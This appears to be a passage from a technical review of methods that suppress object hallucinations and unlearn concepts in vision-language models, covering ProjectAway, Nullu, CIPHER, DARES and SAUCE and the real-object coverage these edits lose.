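Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they leave a weaker trace in the image tokens. Their measurements support the claim of a weaker trace, since the model's internal confidence is lower for absent objects. But a projection subtracts an amount proportional to the component along t, so a strong trace along t doesn't by itself protect a real object. If the model still reports a real object after the edit, it must have evidence of the object that the edit didn't remove.

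Some of that evidence may lie in other directions. The text direction comes from the word "dog", and the image tokens may represent a dog along a direction that only partly overlaps with it. Suppose the cosine between the two is 0.3, an invented value, since Jiang and colleagues do not report the real one. An edit at α = 3.5 then leaves 1 − 3.5 × 0.09, or 68.5%, of the reading along the image's own "dog" direction, by the formula for overlapping directions. A clear dog drops from 2.0 to 1.37 and stays above the reporting threshold of 0.3, while a hallucinated dog drops from 0.4 to 0.27 and falls below it. A weaker trace would then explain the difference after all, although a distant real dog with a reading of 0.4 would also fall below the threshold.

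If this explanation is right, a much stronger edit should remove real objects too. At a strength of 20, the same overlap would bring the reading to −80% of its original value, and even the clear dog would disappear. Bhattacharjee ran a test of this kind on LLaVA-1.5, using 150 COCO photographs in which one object filled 2% to 30% of the frame and the unedited caption named it. The edit projected a text direction out of only the patches inside the object's bounding box, before the language model ran. At a strength of 20, the object disappeared from 54.7% of captions, about eight times the rate for real objects in Jiang and colleagues' test of the same model.

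The captions also kept only 41% of their other content words, though some of this loss may be rephrasing. Doubling the strength to 40 reduced the figure to 5%. Bhattacharjee had more success with directions derived from clusters of similar image patches instead of words. These removed somewhat fewer objects (44.7% at a strength of 20) but kept at least 47% of the other words at every strength up to 160. For one photograph of a truck on a snowy street, the edited model described the street, houses and trees but not the truck, and nothing in the caption suggested an omission. At a lower strength, the cluster directions removed 39.3% of objects, while random edits of the same size removed only 0.7%, so chance rewording explains almost none of the effect.

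The two studies differ in the location and strength of the edit, the patches edited and the photographs used, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Neither study included a probe trained on the edited states, so it is unclear whether the models lost the information about the object or only stopped reporting it. The algebra suggests they only stopped reporting it. If Bhattacharjee's edit strength works as in the projection formula, the edit reverses the component along the erased direction and makes it 19 times as large, so a retrained probe could easily read it.

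The image encoder also appears to spread some information about a real object to tokens elsewhere in the picture. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced all of an object's image tokens with an average token and asked the models to list what they saw. To rule out guesses from context, they used only photographs in which the models did not name the object after an inpainting program removed it. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 19.4%, and the newer InternVL-3.5's fell from 83.3% to 33.2%. When the researchers extended the replaced area two tokens beyond the object on every side, accuracy was still 10.6% and 20.7%, respectively.

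Bhattacharjee's insertion experiment supports the same conclusion. It replaced everything inside the real object's box with synthetic tokens for an absent object. When asked whether the real object was there, LLaVA answered yes in 98.7% of cases before the edit and still did so in 50.0% afterward.

Hallucinated objects depend on much less of the image than real ones do. *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took the image tokens that received the most attention when the model wrote an object's name, and set them to zero before they entered the language model. In one photograph of a fruit stand, zeroing three tokens removed the hallucinated apples and oranges from the caption, and the new caption mentioned the kiwis that were really there. Across the test images, zeroing eight tokens per object removed about 80% of hallucinated objects and 10% of real ones. That split is close to ProjectAway's,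 although EAZY uses no direction. The real objects it removed tended to be small or near the edge of the picture.

ProjectAway checks every image token and edits each one that points toward the object, so untouched tokens cannot explain its results. The timing of the edit might explain them, at least in LLaVA, because the caption's words can still draw on the unedited image tokens in earlier layers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested which layers need this access by blocking all later tokens from attending to the object's image tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy dropped sharply when they blocked the early and middle layers, and hardly changed when they blocked later ones. They also copied the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) from a run with the object into a run without it. The heads that mattered were mostly in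 layers 11 to 16, so an edit at layer 19 comes after the model has read most of the object information from the image tokens.

Che and colleagues found that object words in LLaVA's captions place most of their image attention on the object's own region until about layer 25. This suggests that the model reads the region until a later layer than the blocking experiment indicates, but a model can attend to a region without depending on it, so the blocking experiment is better evidence. The later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B also seem to need little of the image. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) reports that removing the least informative 87.5% of image tokens after layer 21 did not lower the model's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures.

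Timing is not the whole explanation, because InstructBLIP kept 83.8% of the real objects even though it was edited at layer 1, before it could have read much from the image. It lost more real objects than LLaVA, as expected if timing matters, but the two models also differ in their connectors and in the strength of the edit. InternVL-3.5 would allow a better test because its important heads are in layers 16 to 22. If timing matters, an edit at layer 19 should remove more real objects in InternVL-3.5 than in LLaVA.

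### Choosing the targets automatically

In the main test, human labels determined which objects were hallucinated. A deployed system has no such labels, so the automatic version of ProjectAway uses internal confidence, which is the highest probability that the logit lens gives the object's name at any patch and layer. If the name has several tokens, the method uses the most probable one. The model first captions the photograph. The method then treats every object in the caption whose internal confidence is below a threshold as a hallucination, erases them together and generates a new caption. The threshold is 0.2 for InstructBLIP and 0.1 for LLaVA.

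Jiang and colleagues compared the automatic version with beam search, a standard text-generation method that keeps several candidate captions and picks the likeliest. On 500 COCO photographs, the automatic version reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA. The headings of the two CHAIR columns appear to be swapped in this comparison, since the values under CHAIRi are about as large as those for CHAIRs elsewhere in the paper. If so, the share of LLaVA's captions that contained a hallucination fell from 52.4% to 42.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.0% to 12.2%. For this comparison, they don't report how many real objects the captions lost.

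Jiang and colleagues knew that their thresholds would flag some real objects as hallucinations, but accepted this because real objects are hard to erase. However, the removal rates of 6.9% and 16.2% are averages over all the real objects in the captions, while the automatic version targets only those with low confidence. Low confidence is also what is supposed to make hallucinations easy to remove, so these real objects may disappear much more often than average. The paper does not break down removal rates by confidence.

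A test by Che and colleagues gives some idea of how many real objects this could affect. They used internal confidence to classify objects as real or hallucinated in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 200 photographs that reliably provoke hallucinations. This method wrongly flagged 18% of the real objects as hallucinated, and 36% of the objects it flagged were real. These figures would change with a different threshold or different photographs.

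Small and distant real objects are probably most at risk of being erased, though we can only infer this. The score is a maximum over patches, so an object that covers few patches has few chances of a high value. The real objects that EAZY removed were also mostly small or near the edge of the image.

Real objects with broad names may also be wrongly targeted. Jiang and colleagues tested how well the logit lens identifies what an image patch shows. "Toilet" was among the top three guesses for 92.0% of the patches that showed one, but "person" was among them for only 0.5% of the patches that showed a person. They suggest that more specific words, such as "skier" or "girl", appear instead. In their sample captions from LLaVA, "man" scored 96% in one photograph and "woman" 84% in another, while "person" scored 0.4% and 2.1% in two others, far below the 10% threshold. The automatic version might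 therefore target a pedestrian because the caption says "person" rather than "woman". The erasure might not succeed, however, because the projection would subtract little from an image token that barely points toward "person".

Jiang and colleagues repeated the automatic test on two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 23.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% in Cambrian-1. Coverage stayed at exactly 63.12% and 53.28%, which is surprising for an edit that rewrites captions. Even with unchanged coverage, the edited captions could have lost some real objects and gained others. Jiang and colleagues did not separately measure how often the edit removed real and hallucinated objects in these models.

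The score itself works less well on some newer models. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the score ranks a hallucinated object as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 0.5. They compared the score with a rule that ignores the image and ranks objects as more suspicious the later they appear in the caption.

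| Model | Internal confidence | Position in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.786 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.748 | 0.832 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.771 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.698 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.691 | 0.739 |

The position rule did about as well or better on every model. Internal confidence does depend on the picture. When Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a blank grey image with the original caption, the score no longer separated real objects from hallucinated ones. But on Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, the scores of real and hallucinated objects overlap so much that any threshold would either miss many hallucinations or mark many real objects for erasure.

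## Benchmark tests of general hallucination suppression

ProjectAway requires the name of the object to erase. Other methods search for directions that separate false descriptions from true ones in general, and apply the same edit to every picture without naming an object. With these methods, the user doesn't have to decide which objects are hallucinated, but nobody knows in advance which real objects the edit might affect.

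### How Nullu finds its directions

*Nullu* starts from photographs with accurate descriptions and proceeds in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5, a text model from OpenAI, rewrites each description so that it mentions plausible objects that are not in the photograph.
2. The vision-language model processes each photograph twice, once with the true description and once with the false one. At each layer, the method averages the hidden states over all tokens, which gives one vector per run.
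3. It subtracts the true vector from the false one. At each layer, these differences form a matrix E with one row per photograph.
4. It applies singular value decomposition to E, which finds the directions that account for most of the differences, and keeps the first k of them as the columns of a matrix V.
5. In layers 16 to 32, it projects these directions out of the weights W of the small network that works on each position alone: W′ = (I − V Vᵀ) W.

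The value of k is 4 for LLaVA-1.5, 8 for MiniGPT-4 and 16 or 32 for mPLUG-Owl2. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 are also open models from 2023. The new weights replace the old ones, so the edited model needs no hooks and runs as fast as before.

In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens cannot depend on the description that follows them, so they cancel out in the subtraction and E reflects only the text tokens. The directions therefore capture how a false description differs from a true one when the picture is present, not how image tokens differ when an object is missing.

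Nullu changes only one of the two terms that each layer adds to a token's vector, so anything that attention or earlier layers have put along the removed directions stays there. It is therefore also not a linear erasure of the hidden states.

The directions have little to do with particular objects. When the researchers passed them through LLaVA's output matrix, the top words at layer 21 were "middle", "another", "left", "bottom", "top" and "right", and later layers gave words such as "background", "nearby" and "closer". Captions use such words to introduce another thing in the scene. LLaVA is also more likely to use them when the picture is distorted, which the researchers take as a sign that the directions represent tendencies of the language model. In one example, the unedited LLaVA described a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress and added a dining table, chairs, a clock and a person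 in the background. The edited model described a mountainous landscape with a river instead. An edit that discourages remarks about the surroundings could plausibly also make the model omit some real background objects.

Removing more directions did not always reduce hallucination further. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object was 20.2% with k = 2 directions removed, 15.2% with k = 4, 17.8% with k = 8 and 17.2% with k = 16. The k = 4 figure is also the paper's main result, so the paper used the same benchmark to choose k and to report how well the method worked.

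### Altered pictures and steering vectors

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPHER, a method that keeps the true caption and changes the picture. CIPHER uses GPT-3.5 to add false objects to the captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. It then adds noise to each photograph and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove it, guided by the false caption. The result looks much like the original scene but may contain an object that was never there, such as a bunch of grapes. Five versions of each photograph make 25,000 altered pictures.

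The model then processes the true caption once with the original photograph and once with each altered version. CIPHER averages the hidden states over the caption's tokens, takes the differences between the original and altered averages, and applies singular value decomposition to them, as Nullu does. It keeps 8 directions for LLaVA-1.5, 64 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2. During generation, CIPHER leaves the weights unchanged and projects the hidden states in layers 16 to 32 away from these directions at full strength (a = 1 in the projection formula).

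To explain why altered pictures work better than altered captions, Dastmalchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the original states from the altered ones. Accuracy was 73% to 80% for altered captions and 86% to 89% for altered pictures. But the altered pictures had also passed through an image generator, and the classifiers could have detected traces of that. Running the original photographs through the generator with their true captions would be a useful control.

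Steering methods add a vector, whereas Nullu and CIPHER project one out. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical steering method, VTI, which compares the hidden states for an intact image with those for a randomly masked one and adds the resulting direction at every layer. The paper's own method, MESA, replaces random masking with a learned disturbance. A small network alters the image tokens so that the model's word probabilities resemble those for blurred, masked or scrambled pictures, while a penalty keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to normal. The steering direction comes from the difference between the undisturbed and disturbed states.

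DARES, the method in *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November 2026), builds a new vector for each word. It measures how far the model's attention to the image has drifted from where the user's instruction directed it. When the drift is large compared with the rest of the caption, DARES collects features from the parts of the image the model is attending to and adds them in layers 5 to 24. At the default strength, s = 2.5, the added vector is 2.5 times as long as the attention output it is added to.

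### Hallucination and coverage before and after

The table gives percentages before and after each edit.

| Method and source of the figures | Model | Benchmark | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullu (*Nullu*) | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 19.5 → 15.2 | 64.2 → 63.6 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | COCO | 30.1 → 21.4 | 45.9 → 45.8 |
| | mPLUG-Owl2 | COCO | 22.9 → 15.6 | 60.3 → 61.6 |
| CIPHER (Dastmalchi and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 19.5 → 13.1 | 64.2 → 64.6 |
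| | MiniGPT-4 | COCO | 30.1 → 18.5 | 45.9 → 46.0 |
| | mPLUG-Owl2 | COCO | 20.3 → 13.6 | 60.4 → 60.6 |
| Nullu (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 48.8 → 44.8 | 77.7 → 75.1 |
| | Qwen-VL | COCO | 38.7 → 34.2 | 72.7 → 71.8 |
| VTI (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 48.8 → 40.7 | 77.7 → 75.1 |
| | Qwen-VL | COCO | 38.7 → 31.4 | 72.7 → 72.3 |
| MESA (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 48.8 → 31.0 | 77.7 → 75.8 |
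| | Qwen-VL | COCO | 38.7 → 29.0 | 72.7 → 72.7 |
| DARES (*Tell Models Where to Deviate*) | LLaVA-1.5 | AMBER | 33.2 → 22.9 | 50.9 → 50.3 |
| | InstructBLIP | AMBER | 57.7 → 33.9 | 53.5 → 55.2 |
| | Shikra | AMBER | 45.5 → 40.3 | 51.2 → 50.0 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | AMBER | 48.6 → 39.6 | 62.3 → 61.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | AMBER | 27.0 → 20.5 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

The first six rows report hallucination in captions of at most 64 tokens and coverage in captions of at most 256 tokens, with coverage checked against three real objects per image. Nullu used beam search on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and CIPHER used it on all three models, so the "before" figures in those rows also use beam search. Dastmalchi and colleagues compare coverage only with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, so the beam-search coverage figures come from *Nullu*. The Nullu team also supplied the other baselines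 for the CIPHER paper.

CIPHER has the best results in the table. On every model, it cut the share of captions with a hallucination by about a third or more, and coverage rose by at most 0.4 points. With about 1,500 objects, these gains are too small to show that coverage improved, but there is no sign of a loss. Nullu's own tests look similar, with coverage falling slightly on LLaVA-1.5 and rising 1.3 points on mPLUG-Owl2.

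When Zhang and colleagues compared Nullu with their own method, Nullu lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage by 2.6 points on COCO and from 50.9% to 48.2% on AMBER. They used greedy decoding and captions of up to 512 tokens. The longer captions or the different decoding could explain why they found a loss that did not appear in the original Nullu tests.

The largest gain in the table is InstructBLIP's 1.7 points under DARES. Unedited InstructBLIP hallucinates in more than half of its captions, so removing the false objects may leave room for more real ones. Qwen2.5-VL, which hallucinated least of the five models on AMBER, lost 8.4 points. A second benchmark in the same paper supports this. On 300 prompts from Object HalBench, the number of Qwen2.5-VL captions that mentioned none of COCO's 80 object types rose from 22 to 62. For each of the other four models, that number changed by 11 or fewer.

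Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, is the newest model in the table. LLaVA-NeXT is from early 2024, and the others are from 2023. One model is not enough to show that newer models lose more, but good results on LLaVA-1.5 are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

### Do most methods lose coverage?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, compared five other remedies on AMBER and concluded that most sacrifice valid content. The unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B covered 51.0% of objects. Coverage fell to 47.3% with OPERA, 46.4% with DeCo, 50.2% with Devils and 50.7% with PAI, but rose to 52.1% with VCD. These methods change attention weights or word scores, so the results are not direct evidence about linear edits.

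The choice of baseline also exaggerates the losses. OPERA and DeCo ran with beam search, which on its own lowered coverage to 49.7% in the 7B model and from 52.0% to 48.7% in the 13B model. In the 13B model, OPERA's 49.0% and DeCo's 48.5% are almost the same as plain beam search. If we compare each method with its own decoding baseline across the three models tested, coverage fell in 10 of 15 cases, but by more than two points in only three of them.

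Wang and colleagues' own method kept it. Coverage went from 51.0% to 51.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, stayed at 52.0% on the 13B version and rose from 52.0% to 52.3% on Shikra. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, from 31.7% to 24.1% and from 47.0% to 30.3%. The method intervenes only where it finds a problem:

1. For each object in a caption, it finds the three image tokens that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27 and reads them with the logit lens.
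2. If none of them gives a word similar to the object's name, it treats the object as a hallucination, masks the matching patches of the picture and has the model write again.
3. If the object is still in the new caption, the method adds the logit-lens scores of the most-attended image token to the model's word scores, which favours objects that the image tokens support.

In a separate test, 79% of the objects this check flagged were hallucinations and the other 21% were real. Real objects tend to leave evidence in many image tokens, so masking three of the 576 patches would often leave enough for the model to name them anyway.

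### What stronger steering costs

A single before-and-after comparison depends on the steering strength the researchers chose. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* varies this strength, and the trade-off between hallucination and coverage gets worse as it rises. On Qwen2.5-VL, the default strength of s = 2.0 lowered the share of captions with a hallucination by 6.5 points and coverage by 8.4 points. Raising s to 3.5 lowered hallucination by only another 2.0 points and coverage by another 5.8. InstructBLIP also lost its gain as steering got stronger. Its coverage fell from 55.2% to 53.2% when s went from 2.5 to 3.5, and to 48.0% when the researchers also increased the weight of a fixed reference direction.

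The choice of layers made little difference to how much coverage Qwen2.5-VL lost. DARES lowered the model's coverage to between 54.8% and 57.1% whether the researchers steered only the first five layers, only three late layers or a range in between.

On LLaVA-1.5, adding the DARES steering vector alone at every word left hallucinations in only 6.5% of captions but reduced coverage from 50.9% to 17.4%. Scaling the vector dimension by dimension raised coverage to 28.2%. Adding the gate, which limits steering to moments when attention has drifted, raised coverage the most, to 50.3%, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucination from 4.6% to 22.9%. The vector suppresses real and false objects together, and DARES keeps its coverage mostly by using the vector less often.

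### Changes in how the model writes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of such losses in how the model generates text. They fed LLaVA-1.5 fixed captions and recorded, at each step, how far the end-of-text token scored below the highest-scoring other token. The gap was consistently smaller under VTI, which means the model was closer to stopping. Its captions shrank by 19%, from 98.7 to 80.3 on the paper's length measure. Chen and colleagues' position rule showed that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so stopping early removes more false objects than real ones even if the model's perception has not changed.

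Nullu hardly changed the length (97.8) but made rare words more frequent and common words less so. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could lead to overly specific descriptions. It could also affect scoring, because a program that searches captions for COCO's object names and their synonyms may miss a real object that the model describes in an unusual way.

A larger drop in caption length does not always come with a larger drop in coverage. Nullu and VTI both lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage on COCO by 2.6 points, although Nullu shortened the captions by only 1%. On Qwen-VL, VTI shortened the captions by 15% but lowered coverage by only 0.4 points.

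### A stricter threshold or a separate cause?

In the two-coordinate example, a weak projection acted like a stricter threshold for reporting a dog. *Nullu* provides data to test this idea on real models. On POPE's randomly chosen questions, the unedited MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 97% of the objects that were present and 68% of those that were absent. After the edit, it answered yes for 79% and 24%, respectively. Recall fell by almost 19 points, but much of the earlier recall came from the model's tendency to answer yes whether or not the object was present.

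Signal detection theory offers a way to separate readiness to say yes from the ability to tell present objects from absent ones. The measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of yes answers for present objects, F is the share for absent ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives 0. MiniGPT-4 scores 1.42 before the edit and 1.49 after it, and LLaVA-1.5 scores 2.45 and 2.52. The ability barely changed, and the edit mainly made both models less ready to say yes. MiniGPT-4's captions, where a bias toward yes has no direct effect, covered as many objects as before.

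Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, argue that omissions and fabrications (their word for reports of absent objects) are separate problems. In their account, a model omits an object when it has detected the visual features but its confidence is too low to turn them into a word. For example, LLaVA-1.5 answered that there was no spoon in a picture of a person holding one, although the attention heads that usually locate objects attended to the right place. They attribute fabrications to training that has tied the features of one object to the name of another, such as when a model reports a sink in a picture of a toilet because the two often appear together.

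The main experiment divided the image into regions that received high and low attention from these heads. Strengthening attention to the high-attention regions produced more yes answers, and strengthening it to the low-attention regions produced more no answers. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was there. VCD, which compares the model's word scores for a clear and a distorted picture, reduced omissions but added fabrications, and it lowered accuracy on POPE's hardest questions from 83.6% to 79.3%.

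A single threshold explains these results at least as well as two causes do. If attention to the high regions simply makes the model more likely to answer yes, omissions will fall and fabrications will rise, as they did with VCD. The spoon example is not decisive either, because a question about a spoon may direct the model's attention to a hand even if the model has not recognized what the hand is holding. Veikherman and colleagues used probes and found evidence for the right answer in most of the errors they examined, which supports the account of omissions better than attention maps do.

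A stronger argument for two causes would be a remedy that reduces both errors. Si and colleagues noticed that high-attention regions cluster together when an object is present and scatter when it is absent, so they strengthened attention around the centre of those regions. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose to 85.8%. The size of this gain is uncertain. POPE's three settings normally share the same questions about present objects, so recall should be the same in each, but the published scores imply recall of about 82%, 83% and 78%. Even a real gain would show only that the method uses information about an object's presence that the model had neglected, which does not require the two errors to have separate causes.

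### Lost, unreported or cut short

A fall in coverage may come from a loss of information, a loss of report or simply shorter captions. Three checks would tell these cases apart:

| Check | Captions are only shorter | Loss of report | Loss of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the unedited captions to the same length and compare coverage | about equal | lower after the edit | lower after the edit |
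| Ask the edited model about each missing object | usually yes | often no | yes no more often than for absent objects |
| Train a new probe on the edited states | finds the object | finds the object | performs at chance |

A fourth check would make an edit of the same size along random directions. If coverage fell just as much, the loss would come from disturbing the model in general.

The published tests cover only part of this. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* reports that captions on AMBER averaged 74.5 words with DARES and 75.6 without, but it does not specify which of the five models wrote them. If LLaVA-1.5 wrote them, their lengths are not evidence about the much larger loss on Qwen2.5-VL. The paper's OPOPE scores for Qwen2.5-VL imply that recall in captions fell from about 68% to 59%, which confirms the loss but does not explain it. CIPHER's classifiers detect whether a picture or caption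 has been altered, but they were not trained to find a particular object after the edit.

Where shorter captions do not account for the drop, the design of the methods makes loss of report the likelier explanation. DARES and MESA change only the hidden states of the words that the model is writing, so the image tokens keep any information they held about a missing object. Nullu does change image tokens, but only from layer 16 onward, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 reads most object information from them in layers 11 to 16.

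### What an average can hide

Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 labelled objects, of which 100 are bicycles, and a model mentions 80% of every kind. An edit then makes it completely blind to bicycles and changes nothing else. The number of objects it mentions falls from 8,000 to 7,920, and overall recall falls from 80% to 79.2%. In general, total blindness to one category lowers overall recall by

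p × r

where p is the category's share of all labelled objects and r is the model's earlier recall for it. Since r cannot exceed 1, a category that makes up 1% of the objects can cost at most one point.

This is smaller than several of the changes in the table. The 2.6 points that LLaVA-1.5 lost in Zhang and colleagues' test of Nullu could mean that the model became slightly less likely to mention objects of every category, or that it stopped mentioning categories that make up about 3.3% of the objects. A rise in coverage doesn't rule out such a loss either, since InstructBLIP's gain of 1.7 points would be large enough to hide the complete loss of a category with a 1% share.

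The limit of one point applies when a benchmark pools all objects, as CHAIR does. AMBER averages over images, so p becomes the category's average share of the objects in an image. In a POPE run with 500 images and three present objects per image, a category that makes up 1% of the present objects accounts for 15 of the 1,500 questions about them. If recall was 89%, missing every object in the category would lower recall by about 0.9 points, while the sampling error of overall recall is about 0.8 points.

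Zhang and colleagues break down hallucinations by word, and MESA reduced hallucinations most for common words such as "chair", "car" and "person". Real chairs, cars and people are also common in COCO, so the same breakdown for real objects would show whether the edit also made the model less likely to mention them when they were present. Rare categories would need extra photographs. With 100 pictures of bicycles, a fall in recall from 80% to zero would be clear, but a fall of 10 points could be due to chance if the edited and unedited models were tested on different pictures.

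## Experiments that remove a kind of perception on purpose

Hallucination remedies suppress real objects by accident, but other researchers have deliberately tried to make a model miss one chosen thing, such as fish or written words, while it perceives the rest of the picture normally. They usually want to protect privacy or stop text from misleading the model, but their results are also the most direct evidence on whether selective blindness is possible.

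### How SAUCE suppresses a concept

*SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a vision-language model unlearn a concept, meaning stop mentioning it, without retraining the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find what to change in the image encoder's hidden states, then edits them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very long list of learned features. It has two steps:

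z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂ z + b

Here x is the hidden state and z holds one activation for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or positive. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active for any image. Nobody specifies what the features should represent, but many end up each responding to one kind of thing. Li and colleagues show a feature for trains, one for violins and one for toilets.

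The autoencoder was trained on about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Its input is the state of the image encoder's second-to-last layer. For LLaVA-1.5, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, 64 for each number in that state. Training took about 54 hours on one H100 chip.

To suppress "fish", SAUCE then takes these steps:

1. It runs images with and without fish through the encoder and averages each feature's activation over each group.
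2. It divides each average by the total for all features in the same group, which gives the feature's share of the activity. Features whose share is much larger for the fish images count as fish features.
3. While the model runs, it multiplies the activations of the fish features by −0.5 and leaves the others alone.
4. It decodes the result and passes it on in place of the original state.

Changing an activation from zᵢ to −0.5 zᵢ subtracts 1.5 zᵢ times the feature's direction. The edit therefore resembles a projection at strength a = 1.5, except that the autoencoder determines how much "fish" there is to subtract. Suppressing another concept requires about 200 images of it but no further training.

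### What the edited models stopped reporting

Li and colleagues tested 60 concepts on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision: 20 objects, 10 sports, 10 colours, 10 emotions and 10 materials. Each concept had 50 test images. They used five measures, all in percent:

- **Left out of descriptions:** the model describes the image in detail, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, checks whether the description mentions the concept. The score is the share of descriptions that don't.
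- **Denied when asked:** the share of images for which the model no longer confirms the concept in answer to a yes/no question.
- **Kept, same domain:** the share of other concepts of the same type, such as other objects, that the model still reports.
- **Kept, other domains:** the same share for concepts of other types.
- **MME:** a general benchmark that includes counting, positions and landmarks.

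| Model and concepts | Left out of descriptions | Denied when asked | Kept, same domain | Kept, other domains | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects and sports | 86.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, objects and sports | 93.8 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, colours, emotions and materials | 83.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, colours, emotions and materials | 86.3 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 90.7 |

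For one photograph, the edited model still described the person, the hand and the tree, but it called the fish "a large odd-shaped object". A reader could not tell from such a description that the model has trouble recognizing fish. The strongest competing method on descriptions of objects and sports retrains the model to refuse questions about the concept. This method scored 74.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and 78.0% on Llama-3.2-Vision, and the retrained model often refused to describe the image at all.

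ProjectAway removed far fewer real objects from LLaVA's captions, but Jiang and colleagues had tuned it to preserve real objects. Another difference is that SAUCE edits the image tokens before the language model receives them, so none of the language model's layers can read the unedited tokens.

The 86.3% probably overstates the effect of the edit, because the results don't include scores for the unedited models. The objects include the bulbul, a songbird, and the langur, a monkey. If unedited LLaVA already describes a bulbul as a small bird, GPT-4o may count the bulbul as forgotten before any edit. This would not explain the lead over the rival methods, which were tested on the same concepts.

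The edited models also lost some of what they were supposed to keep, including about one in ten of the other objects and sports on LLaVA-1.5. Some of this loss may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which affects every image, even those without the target concept. Running the autoencoder without changing any features would show how much.

Overlapping features could explain another part. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found that different concepts often share features in image generators, because the training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but not keeping concepts apart. SAUCE's scores fit this pattern, since the models kept fewer concepts from the target's own domain than from other domains in all four rows of the table, though the differences are only 0.7 to 3.1 points.

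Some edited descriptions replaced the concept with something false. For a picture of a red-headed bird on a branch, suppressing "bird" produced a description of a large red and black cat. Suppressing "green" changed the tree to yellow in the description, but it also changed the bird to brown and white. Another description gave a volleyball player a tennis ball and a tennis court. All of these count as successes on the first measure because the description doesn't mention the target. CHAIR would count the cat as a hallucination, but not the "odd-shaped object".

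In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that such substitutions are a general risk of unlearning. If a model becomes less likely to produce one word, it must become more likely to produce others, and some of those may name objects that aren't there. Their method retrains the image encoder with a penalty for naming the target and a reward for naming a broader category, such as "animal" for a dog, which is less informative but still true. They report average scores above 98% for both forgetting and retention, with almost no hallucination.

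### Whether a suppressed concept can be recovered

Li and colleagues tried to recover the suppressed objects and sports from LLaVA-1.5 in two ways, by translating the questions into Chinese and by reducing the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits each. SAUCE's yes/no score dropped by about 5%, while the scores of two of the retraining methods dropped by more than 10%.

Neither test is a strong challenge to SAUCE. Lower precision can bring back a concept if unlearning changed the weights only slightly, because rounding may undo those changes, but SAUCE leaves the weights unchanged. Translating the question doesn't alter the edited image states. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried hints in the prompt and further training, and concluded that many unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. They excluded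 methods that act while the model runs, such as SAUCE, because two of their three attacks require an unlearned model that can be trained further.

A probe trained on the edited states would be more informative, but Li and colleagues did not train one. Such a probe could probably still detect the fish, because multiplying an activation by −0.5 reverses its sign without erasing it, much as a projection stronger than a = 1 does. SAUCE therefore most likely stops the model from reporting the fish without removing the information about it.

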